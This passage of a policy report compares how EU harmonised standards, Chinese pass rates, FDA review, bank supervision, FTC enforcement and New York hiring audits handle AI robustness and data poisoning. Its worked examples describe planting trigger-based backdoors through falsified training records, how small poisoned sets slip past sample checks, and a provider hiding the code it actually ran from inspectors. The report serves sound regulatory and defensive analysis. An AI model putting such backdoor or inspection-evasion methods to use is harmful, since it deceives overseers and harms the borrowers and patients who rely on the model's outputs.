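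| **Confidentiality attacks** | Return a decision without the exact score | Look for unusual numbers of queries | Block the account | Remove the output that leaks data | Limit queries per account |
| **Model flaws** | Review the design | Test extreme inputs | Suspend the affected function | Correct the flaw | Fall back on a simpler model |

The grid helps reveal gaps in a company's measures. A company with careful records and hashes has entries under "prevent" and "detect", but it may have no plan for what to do if it finds a false record. The grid does not show how well any measure works. "Detect" gets the same space for poisoned data as for unusual numbers of queries, although counting queries is easy and a well-designed backdoor may be impossible to find.

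A single clause of about a page covers threats to generative models, such as chatbots, and it lacks the five subdivisions. That seems brief, given how many products now depend on these models.

The standard gives organisational measures less weight than technical ones. Its scope includes both, but the recommended organisational controls are in an "informative" annex, which contains advice rather than requirements. The annex listing AI-specific assets is "normative", meaning it is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

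### Tests, alternatives and remaining risk

The clause on testing has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and the exploitation of a model or algorithm. It also includes combined tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and can adapt to a defence.

Three further headings correspond to weaknesses in the experiments on data manipulation. "Attacker knowledge assumptions" covers how much the attacker knows, which distinguishes white-box from black-box tests. "Life cycle triggers" covers the events that call for testing, which could include a new batch of data. "Acceptance criteria" covers the results a system must achieve to pass, which Article 9 already requires the provider to set beforehand.

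The draft also contains four principles for interpreting it. Two of them are that providers can apply it to systems that are not high-risk, and that it does not replace requirements on other subjects, such as data governance or conventional cybersecurity. The other two are more important for inspectors. The first of these is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk, so following the standard does not guarantee security against every attack. This agrees with the mathematical results on undetectable backdoors.

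If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because defences that suit a small image classifier may be unusable on a large language model. But a provider could also describe any expensive check as unattainable, so an inspector should ask what the check would have cost and how the alternative performed in the same test.

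### A worked example with a data broker

Suppose a company sells credit-scoring software to banks. It trains its model on records of 500,000 past loans, each with the borrower's details and a label showing whether they repaid. A data broker supplied 10,000 (2%) of these records. The example follows the draft's stages, but the company, its measures and all the figures are invented.

**Circumstances and assets.** The company lists the broker's file, its other records, the training software, the model and the score above which banks approve a loan. It stores a hash of the broker's file with the delivery date. While compiling the list, it notices that all of the broker's records concern borrowers under 25. The training data contain only 25,000 such borrowers, and the broker supplied 40% of their records. The 2% figure therefore greatly understates the broker's influence on the model's scores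 for young applicants.

The vulnerability is that the company cannot see from its own data whether the broker's borrowers repaid, because it did not make the loans. The threat is that a dishonest employee of the broker could add 100 false records, all labelled "repaid", that share an unusual combination of details, such as a loan for a musical instrument and a phone contract exactly 37 months old. The employee could then sell the combination to people who would normally be refused a loan.

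**Risk.** If 200 buyers each default on €8,000, the banks lose €1.6 million. The company judges this unlikely but too costly to ignore. It also notes that false records labelled "not repaid" could make the model reject honest young applicants. This would cost the banks much less but could breach the applicants' rights.

**Measures.** The company picks 300 of the broker's 10,000 records at random and checks each with the lender that made the loan. If 100 of the 10,000 are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.97^100, or 5%. The check will probably catch an attack with 100 or more false records but could miss a smaller one, so the model must withstand up to 100 false records.

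To test for poisoning, testers alter 100 of the broker's records in a copy of the training data and retrain the model on that copy. They take 2,000 applications that the normal model rejects, add the secret combination to each and count how many the retrained model approves. The company set the maximum acceptable result in advance at 1%, or 20 applications.

The altered model approves 120 applications (6%), so the system fails. The company then changes the training so that the model can use a combination of details only if at least 200 records from other sources also contain it. The testers know this rule and look for combinations that satisfy it. With the most successful one, the model approves eight applications (0.4%), and the system passes.

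The new rule may make the model less accurate for young borrowers, because the model can no longer learn any genuine patterns that appear only in the broker's file. The company therefore has to measure the model's accuracy for applicants under 25 again.

**File entry.** The entry for the technical documentation could look like this:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | The broker supplied 10,000 of 500,000 records, including 40% of those on borrowers under 25 |
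| Vulnerability | The company cannot confirm most of the broker's repayment labels |
| Threat | False records teach the model to approve a secret combination of details |
| Risk | Possible loss of €1.6 million; the head of credit modelling accepts the risk that remains after the measures |
| Measures | Random check of 300 records (none false); minimum of 200 supporting records from other sources |
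| Test | 100 altered records; testers knew the measures; 8 of 2,000 applications approved; limit 20 |
| Instructions for use | Banks should tell the company about groups of defaults with unusual details in common |

An inspector can check this entry by asking for the 300 records and repeating the test. The result covers only up to 100 false records and the combinations the testers tried. The random check assumes that the original lenders answer honestly. If the broker sends a new file, the company has to repeat the test and the random check.

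If the broker refused to name the original lenders, the company could buy records on some of the same borrowers from a second broker and compare the labels. Under the draft's principle on alternatives, it would have to explain in the file why it could not use the better check. The comparison would be of little use if both brokers bought their data from the same source.

### The drafts on data quality, accuracy and robustness

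prEN 18284 addresses the quality of the broker's genuine records, which the cybersecurity draft does not cover. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics and methods for assessing whether training, validation and test datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct, the qualities named in Article 10(3).

Following one draft can make it harder for the credit-scoring company to follow the other. Suppose 10% of the banks' applicants are under 25, but only 3% of the training records concern borrowers of that age. Adding the broker's file raises that share to 5%, which makes the data more representative but also gives an outsider more control over what the model learns. The company should therefore calculate a supplier's share of the records for each group of people as well as for the whole dataset.

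In July 2026, prEN 18284 and the draft standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, were still under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. A European technical report on data governance appeared in 2024, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

Work on accuracy and robustness is further behind. JTC 21 has rearranged the prEN 18229 series, which covers both. Part 2 was going to cover accuracy and robustness but now covers transparency, though a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, still uses the old title. Accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for Part 5. No draft of Part 5 was known by December 2026.

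Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which covers logging, has been at enquiry since 28 May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027. It includes changes in accuracy, security status and data quality among the events that a log can record. Logging can reveal a decline in performance, but it does not set a required level.

EN 18286 took about a year from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the robustness standard would have to reach enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready when the duties for credit scoring begin in December 2027. No draft is known, so this looks unlikely. Providers may then have to comply with the robustness part of Article 15 without a harmonised standard, using legally non-binding guidance such as AESIA's.

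### International standards and voluntary guidance

The ISO/IEC 5259 series includes finished international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, covering vocabulary, measures and management. On 24 November 2026, officials announced at a press conference organised by China's market regulator that the EU had adopted Part 4, which covers processes for data quality. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the standard was developed under Chinese leadership and would be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements.

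The announcement probably overstates the standard's legal role. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, but the adopted standard gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act until the Commission cites it for that purpose. Part 4 could still help the credit-scoring company organise its checks of the broker's file, but because it is a process standard, the company would have to decide for itself how many wrong labels to accept.

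ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, has already published a European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, which sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. It has 13 principles across five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They include identifying and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, testing, monitoring behaviour and disposing of data properly. Disposal is easy to overlook, but an old copy of the training data can still leak.

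EN 304 223, an ETSI standard, is broader than prEN 18282 because it also covers the infrastructure on which a system runs. Its "EN" label does not make it a harmonised standard. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, and following EN 304 223 gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 15. The provider can still use it as evidence of good practice.

US guidance is voluntary too. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, and NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development recommends checking the integrity of training data before use. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published advice on securing AI data. It covers the data supply chain, maliciously altered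 data and data drift, a gradual form of distribution shift. It recommends tracking provenance, using hashes to detect changes and signing approved versions of a dataset.

Neither hashes nor signatures would reveal the 100 records that the broker's employee had falsified before delivery.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Document | Subject | Status | Legal weight under the AI Act |
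|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft | None yet; intended for Article 15(5) |
| prEN 18284 | Dataset quality and governance | Under development | None yet |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft | None yet |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy; robustness | Under development since August 2026 | None yet |
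| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality | Published; European adoption of Part 4 reported | No known citation |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI security | Published | No presumption |
| NIST and CISA guidance | Risk management, secure development and data security | Published | None; voluntary US guidance |

### Whether general standards are specific enough

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of a system's performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. The use case, data and model then determine which tests and metrics are suitable. For example, a credit-scoring model might need to identify a stable share of future defaulters when unemployment rises, and an X-ray model might need to find a stable share of pneumonia cases when the scanner is replaced.

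In its request, the Commission recognises that providers need a range of technical options they can assess for their system's purpose. *Lost in Vagueness* objects that the planned standards are "horizontal", meaning they apply to every sector, and do not yet offer this detail. It proposes several layers of standards that would account for each system's context.

One possible reply is that a horizontal standard can still make providers choose and justify a metric, a disturbance and a limit. The cybersecurity draft takes roughly this approach, starting with the system's circumstances and ending with acceptance criteria. JTC 21 is also working on more specific methods for evaluating computer vision systems. Detailed standards for every sector would take time. The average European standard already takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time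 amid innovation pressures*.

This reply answers only half of the objection. If one credit-scoring company allows a poisoning attack to succeed in 1% of cases and another allows 10%, both can document their choice, but an inspector still cannot tell whether 10% is acceptable. Someone has to set minimum levels for particular uses, and until a standard does, providers will largely set their own.

### Speed and secrecy in standard-setting

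In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster procedure for the delayed AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, they can skip the formal vote that normally follows. Several members of the technical committee warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. Critics also objected to having a smaller group draft the standards.

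CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. But CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the two bodies skip the vote, they will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. If someone points out during the enquiry that a poisoning test misses a common attack, for example, the first version could still include the faulty test, and providers could rely on it if the Commission cited that version. Under this procedure, the Commission's own review is therefore the main chance to correct a serious mistake before the standard takes legal effect.

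The other dispute is about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants, and the minutes and working documents. It argues that harmonised standards should meet openness rules similar to those for other EU law because they form part of that law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016.

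The Commission answered that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that the Commission cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law. It stressed its own supervision. Seven officials attend JTC 21's work as observers, without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society. In reply to an earlier request for documents, the Commission had said it held no records of the experts' affiliations.

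Officials supervising the process can catch a standard that contradicts the Act. They are less able to tell whether an acceptance criterion is lenient because the evidence supports it or because the experts who drafted it sell the systems it covers. To judge this, outsiders would need to know at least who the experts work for. Publishing full minutes might make experts more guarded, but a list of their employers would not reveal what anyone had argued.

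In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but that important questions about transparency remained. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Court had not decided whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked for more transparency in standard-setting.

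The Commission had already proposed new rules in October 2026. According to the Brussels Times, they would add transparency duties, strengthen participation by small firms and civil society, give free access to standards developed under EU law and cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council have not yet examined the proposal, so it will probably come too late for the first versions of the AI standards.

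## How other laws and sector regulators require robustness

Other authorities set robustness requirements that are more specific than the AI Act's general duties. Chinese officials apply numerical pass rates, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. Bank supervisors expect banks to keep checking the models they use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts after a product has harmed people or its maker has misled customers.

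South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's general duties. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Providers of "high-impact" AI, such as loan-screening systems, need a risk-management plan, human supervision and records of their safety measures. They must also be able to give an overview of the training data where technically feasible, but the Act has no data-quality standard like Article 10's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

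### Pass rates in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The figures for these requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard applies mainly to public-facing services that can shape opinion, and supports their registration. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

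| What is checked | Sample | Limit | Part of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random, no fixed size | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content | Main text |
| Each type of training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Each type of training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
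| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable | Limit in main text, sample in appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% | Appendix |

The appendix is "for reference", so only the 5% and 90% limits are strictly requirements. The "T" in the standard's number marks the whole document as recommended, but in practice it becomes an obligation when the regulator relies on it, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial website. CSET doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing hard and releasing new models quickly.

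Most of the figures concern content control. "Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Some of these would concern regulators in any country, but others are political censorship. A model could meet these limits and still be unreliable, because ordinary factual mistakes do not count towards the 5%. The standard treats inaccuracy as a separate risk for services such as medical or financial information, and counts it only when testing the model's answers.

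Most of the rules on data quality give no figures. Data in each language and of each type must come from several sources. Labellers must pass an assessment, and a different person must review their work. If a spot check finds inaccurate labels, the provider must have the whole batch relabelled, which is stricter than Article 10 of the AI Act.

The security rules give no figures either. Providers must regularly inspect models for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection and other attacks, and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves customers. They can use different computers or separate the environments only in software, for example with virtual networks. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted data security specifications for generative artificial intelligence pre-training standards* reports that a companion standard requires a record of the source of every training sample.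 For AI-generated samples used in fine-tuning, the record should include the version of the model that generated them. This would help trace subliminal learning, which a reviewer may not see in the text.

In an invented example, a company registers a medical chatbot trained on 100 million documents, and inspectors read 4,000 of them. The company passes if at most 160 (4%) are unacceptable. If 5% of the full dataset is unacceptable, the inspectors can expect to find about 200 such documents, and the company has a 0.2% chance of passing. If the true share is 3%, it will almost certainly pass. The check therefore measures common faults well, and it works equally well for a much larger dataset.

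The same check would almost certainly miss a backdoor planted with 250 documents. The inspectors have a 1% chance of reading at least one of them, and the company would still pass even if they did. The software check covers 10 million documents, including about 25 of the poisoned ones, but it searches for prohibited content, and a document with a harmless trigger phrase followed by gibberish contains none.

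The 90% limit for answers has a different weakness. The provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model. If the provider uses the same questions for both, test data leaks into training and the score will be too high, so an inspector should test the model with new questions.

For backdoors, the assessor checks that the provider has a detection method and has kept records of using it. The standard does not set a minimum detection rate, so a provider could pass with a method that rarely finds backdoors.

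The main advantage of fixed limits is that providers know the target and inspectors can apply it consistently. The standard also lists the organisations that drafted it, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. The European Commission said it held no records of the affiliations of the experts writing the AI Act standards.

### Review before sale for medical devices

Most AI medical devices need FDA authorisation before going on sale in the United States. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For class II, it can write "special controls", which are binding requirements for one type of device.

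On 30 November 2026, the FDA published an order on software that analyses images from a swallowable camera capsule. Its special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Critics say the EU's planned standards, which apply to every sector, lack this kind of detail. But the FDA needs a separate set of controls for each type of product, and it published this order almost three years after the classification first applied, in December 2023.

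The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft marked "not for implementation", gives the fullest account of what manufacturers should submit for AI devices in general. It recommends that they describe where their data came from, how they cleaned and labelled the data, and how they kept the test data away from the developers. Labellers should work without seeing each other's decisions. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

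The draft also advises manufacturers to process test data only in ways that match real use. For example, a company might test its X-ray system on 1,000 images, 100 of them blurred. The system is correct on 90% of the sharp images and 60% of the blurred ones, or 87% overall. If the company deletes the blurred images, it can report 90%, but hospitals will get 87% unless the finished product also rejects blurred images.

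Testing at three sites would help reveal whether a model works only at the hospital where it was trained, but not whether it relies on a shortcut that works at all three, such as the patient's sex in the COVID-19 studies. The draft therefore also recommends reporting results separately for different patient groups, sites and types of equipment.

Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists seven AI risks named in the draft's cybersecurity section: data poisoning, model inversion or theft, evasion, data leakage, overfitting (learning peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere), bias and performance drift. The last three can arise without an attacker, but the FDA treats them as problems an attacker could also cause or exploit. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to know whether a fault was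 deliberate before dealing with it, which avoids a difficulty in the AI Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity.

The draft already seems to influence reviews. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about topics such as data control and poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises on such questions, and its clients may not be typical. Still, manufacturers would be unwise to ignore the draft just because it is not final.

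The documents differ in legal weight:

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Cybersecurity of devices that can connect to the internet | Binding law |
| General guidance on device cybersecurity | Secure design and documents for review | Final since 2023; newer version from February 2026 |
| Guidance on change plans | Changes to AI devices approved in advance | Final |
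| Guidance on the AI life cycle | Data, testing, AI security and monitoring | Draft |
| Paper on generative AI | Possible methods of review | For discussion only |

The FDA made finalising the life-cycle guidance a top priority for the year starting October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). An earlier FDA list had put it in the second tier. Even final guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it must convince FDA reviewers that its own method is adequate.

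### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer may need a new FDA review each time it significantly changes a device, which is impractical for a model that it retrains regularly. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025, following a version from December 2024.

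The X-ray company's plan might let it retrain the model every year on images from new hospitals and use the new version if it finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases in a fresh test. The plan should also limit the number of attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent.

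Change plans also create a security problem, because the FDA approves the plan before the new images exist. An attacker could poison a later batch, and the company would train the model on it through an approved procedure. The plan should state who may supply images, how the company will check them and how it can return to the previous version of the model.

Review before sale can stop a faulty product before it reaches patients. But reviewers see only what the manufacturer submits, at one point in the product's life, and early recalls of authorised AI devices suggest that they miss some faults.

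Generative AI makes this harder, because nobody can test every question a doctor might type. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that one option is to assess these devices somewhat like human clinicians, with tests of knowledge, safety and communication followed by a trial under realistic conditions. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would get products sooner but bear more of the risk. The sepsis studies also showed that a model's accuracy is hard to measure once doctors act on its predictions.

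### Continuing supervision in banks

A credit-scoring model can pass its tests and still fail when the economy changes. US bank supervisors have therefore long expected banks to validate models independently and keep monitoring them. Their main guidance from 2011 was a letter called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve replaced on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervise banks, issued the same guidance.

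SR 26-2 keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means that objective experts examine a model critically. They need enough independence to disagree with its developers and enough authority to get it changed. Validation normally takes place before first use and has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** Do the design, assumptions and data make sense for the model's purpose?
- **Outcomes analysis:** Do the predictions match what happened?
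- **Ongoing monitoring:** Does the model still work as customers, products and markets change?

If a bank's model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 500 do, outcomes analysis reveals a problem, whether the cause is a recession or a backdoor that someone sold to 200 dishonest applicants. This is an advantage over a check that looks only for known attacks. But the bank finds out after it has lost the money, and it learns nothing about honest applicants whom the model wrongly rejected.

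JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 show that validation can also fail. The bank lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives shortly after it introduced a new statistical model for measuring their risk. Its internal investigation found that a spreadsheet divided the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the spreadsheet calculated a change of 20% rather than 40%. The error made the trades look safer than they were, though it did not cause them to lose money. The bank's reviewers had approved the model even though SR 11-7 was already in force.

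The new US guidance contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences, so a bank that followed only this definition could overlook harm to rejected applicants.

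SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should still choose suitable controls for these systems, but the guidance does not specify which. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this gap. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that supervisors plan to ask for information on both technologies. The exclusion is understandable in a text built around numerical predictions, but it leaves out the systems whose behaviour is hardest to validate.

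The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a model from an outside supplier. The bank should still learn how the supplier developed the model and compare its predictions with real outcomes. The broker's 100 false records in the earlier example would be hard to find this way, because the bank would be two steps removed from the people who wrote them.

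The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Unlike SR 26-2, it is binding. Firms must protect the integrity of their data, test their computer systems and report major incidents. At least every three years, selected firms must also have specialists simulate real attacks on their live systems. If a bank depends on an outside computing service for an important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank that uses a supplier's credit-scoring service for such a function could therefore ask to see how the supplier controls its training data.

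DORA covers the security and continuity of computer systems, not the accuracy of a model's predictions. A lender with reliable systems and unaltered records could comply and still use a model trained on too few young borrowers. DORA therefore complements model validation but does not replace it.

### Enforcement after harm or false claims

The FTC can act against an unreliable AI system without an AI-specific law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Companies need evidence for what they tell customers, but they do not have to submit their products to the FTC in advance.

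IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, claimed that its product had no gender or racial bias and was among the most accurate on the market. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. IntelliVision had also advertised training on millions of faces but had used images of only about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The FTC finalized its order in January 2025. Under the order, IntelliVision may claim that its software is unbiased only if it can show "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

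No ordinary test could have supported the claim of zero bias. Even if the software made no mistakes on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, its true error rate for either group could still be about 0.3%. A company can honestly report the test and this margin, but it can't honestly claim that no difference exists.

The case against the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned harm to shoppers rather than to the software's buyers. Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused customers the system had wrongly matched. According to the FTC, the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, gave it poor-quality images and did not monitor its errors. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. MyChesCo's *FTC Takes Action Against IntelliVision Over Misleading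 AI Claims* mentions such a ban on a "major retailer" as part of the same crackdown.

A retailer could have seen from a simple calculation that it should test its facial recognition system before using it. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. If it compares each customer with 20,000 stored images, a store with 1,000 customers a day can expect 20 false alerts daily. Staff would confront innocent people every day despite the low error rate per comparison.

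The FTC can also require a company to delete models built on improperly obtained data. In 2021, it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it collected from children without parental consent. Rite Aid had to delete its images and the algorithms developed from them.

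These orders take away the benefit of using the data, which a fine might not do. They also give companies a reason to keep provenance records, because a company that can't tell which photos went into which model may have to delete all its models instead of just one. But an order cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. None of these cases concerned poisoned data.

The main advantage of enforcement after harm is flexibility, because the FTC can apply the same law to facial recognition, chatbots and products that don't exist yet. The drawback is that people may be harmed before the FTC acts. An order binds only the company concerned, and under Section 5 the FTC can generally impose a fine only if the company later breaks the order. If a company makes no claims about accuracy, the FTC cannot accuse it of making false ones and must instead show that its conduct was unfair.

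### How the four methods handle the same faults

The table compares the methods on three faults. The entries follow from the design of the rules, not from measured failure rates.

| Method | Many bad examples in the data | A few planted examples | Decline after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pass rates | Good at finding prohibited content, weaker on factual errors | Very unlikely to find them | New assessment after major updates, plus regular monitoring |
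| FDA review | Likely to find errors that affect the test results | May reveal weak control over who supplies data | Depends on monitoring after sale |
| Bank supervision | Finds them if predictions differ from outcomes | Usually finds them only after losses | Strongest method, if outcomes become known |
| FTC enforcement | Acts if claims are false or people suffer harm | Acts only after someone discovers the harm | Acts only after someone discovers the harm |

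Planted examples are the hardest fault for all four to address. The FDA's questions about data control are the most useful response because they concern who could have altered the data rather than whether the altered examples look suspicious. An authority that prefers pass rates could add such a question and still use pass rates.

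## Whether audits and conformity checks work

Asking who could have altered a product's data helps only if somebody checks the answer. The AI Act has two routes for conformity assessment. In "internal control", the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the law. On the other route, they are checked by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides* describes self-assessment as the normal route for most high-risk systems. The table is based on *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an unofficial guide.

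| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider applied harmonised standards | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if it did not apply them or none exist | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product |

The X-ray company would normally need a notified body, because EU law requires one for most diagnostic software. The credit-scoring company may assess itself, although a poisoned model could prevent thousands of people from getting a loan.

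Providers of biometric systems need a notified body when the relevant harmonised standards are not available, according to VDE, a German engineering and testing organisation. By December 2026, the only harmonised standard known to have been cited was the one on quality management. If the others are still unavailable in December 2027, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body, and there may be too few of them. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission reported delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. The final law simplifies procedures for these bodies, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. That may increase their number, but it does not give them staff who can test a model for poisoning.

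### What inspectors may see

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products already on sale. For credit scoring by a bank, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. *Article 74*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out their powers. Providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test datasets where their task requires it, if appropriate through a remote connection. They can see the source code only after a reasoned request, and only if it is both necessary for judging whether the system complies and checks of the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The authorities must keep what they learn confidential.

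Inspectors with access to the datasets could run checks that can't be replaced by reading the provider's own report. For example, they could search for patients who appear in both the training and the test images, or ask lenders to confirm a sample of a data broker's records.

However, the provision covers only data used to develop a system. It does not mention the model's parameters or the documents a chatbot looks up after release, which an attacker can also poison. To see either, an inspector would have to rely on the authorities' general powers under EU product law, which Article 74 leaves in place.

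Inspectors may find the conditions for seeing source code easier to meet than they look. They could argue that data and documents are not enough because they would not reveal backdoors like the ones Goldwasser and colleagues hid in the random numbers used for training. But the provider could still hand over clean code instead of the code it ran.

The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office wider powers over certain systems built on general-purpose models and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The duties in Articles 10 and 15 do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how well inspectors enforce them. The best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from a New York City law on hiring.

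### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish the results. The main measure is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

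For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these audits in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published the notice that the law requires for applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published the notice.

The 95% of employers with missing audits did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two employers using identical software could reach different conclusions. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer uses no such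 software, considers itself exempt or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful.

The study covered employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

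Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools fall below this level and that some clients had paid for an audit but not published it. An employer has a reason to withhold a poor ratio, because it could help someone sue, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers withheld bad results, but their data fit that explanation.

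### What the published audits left out

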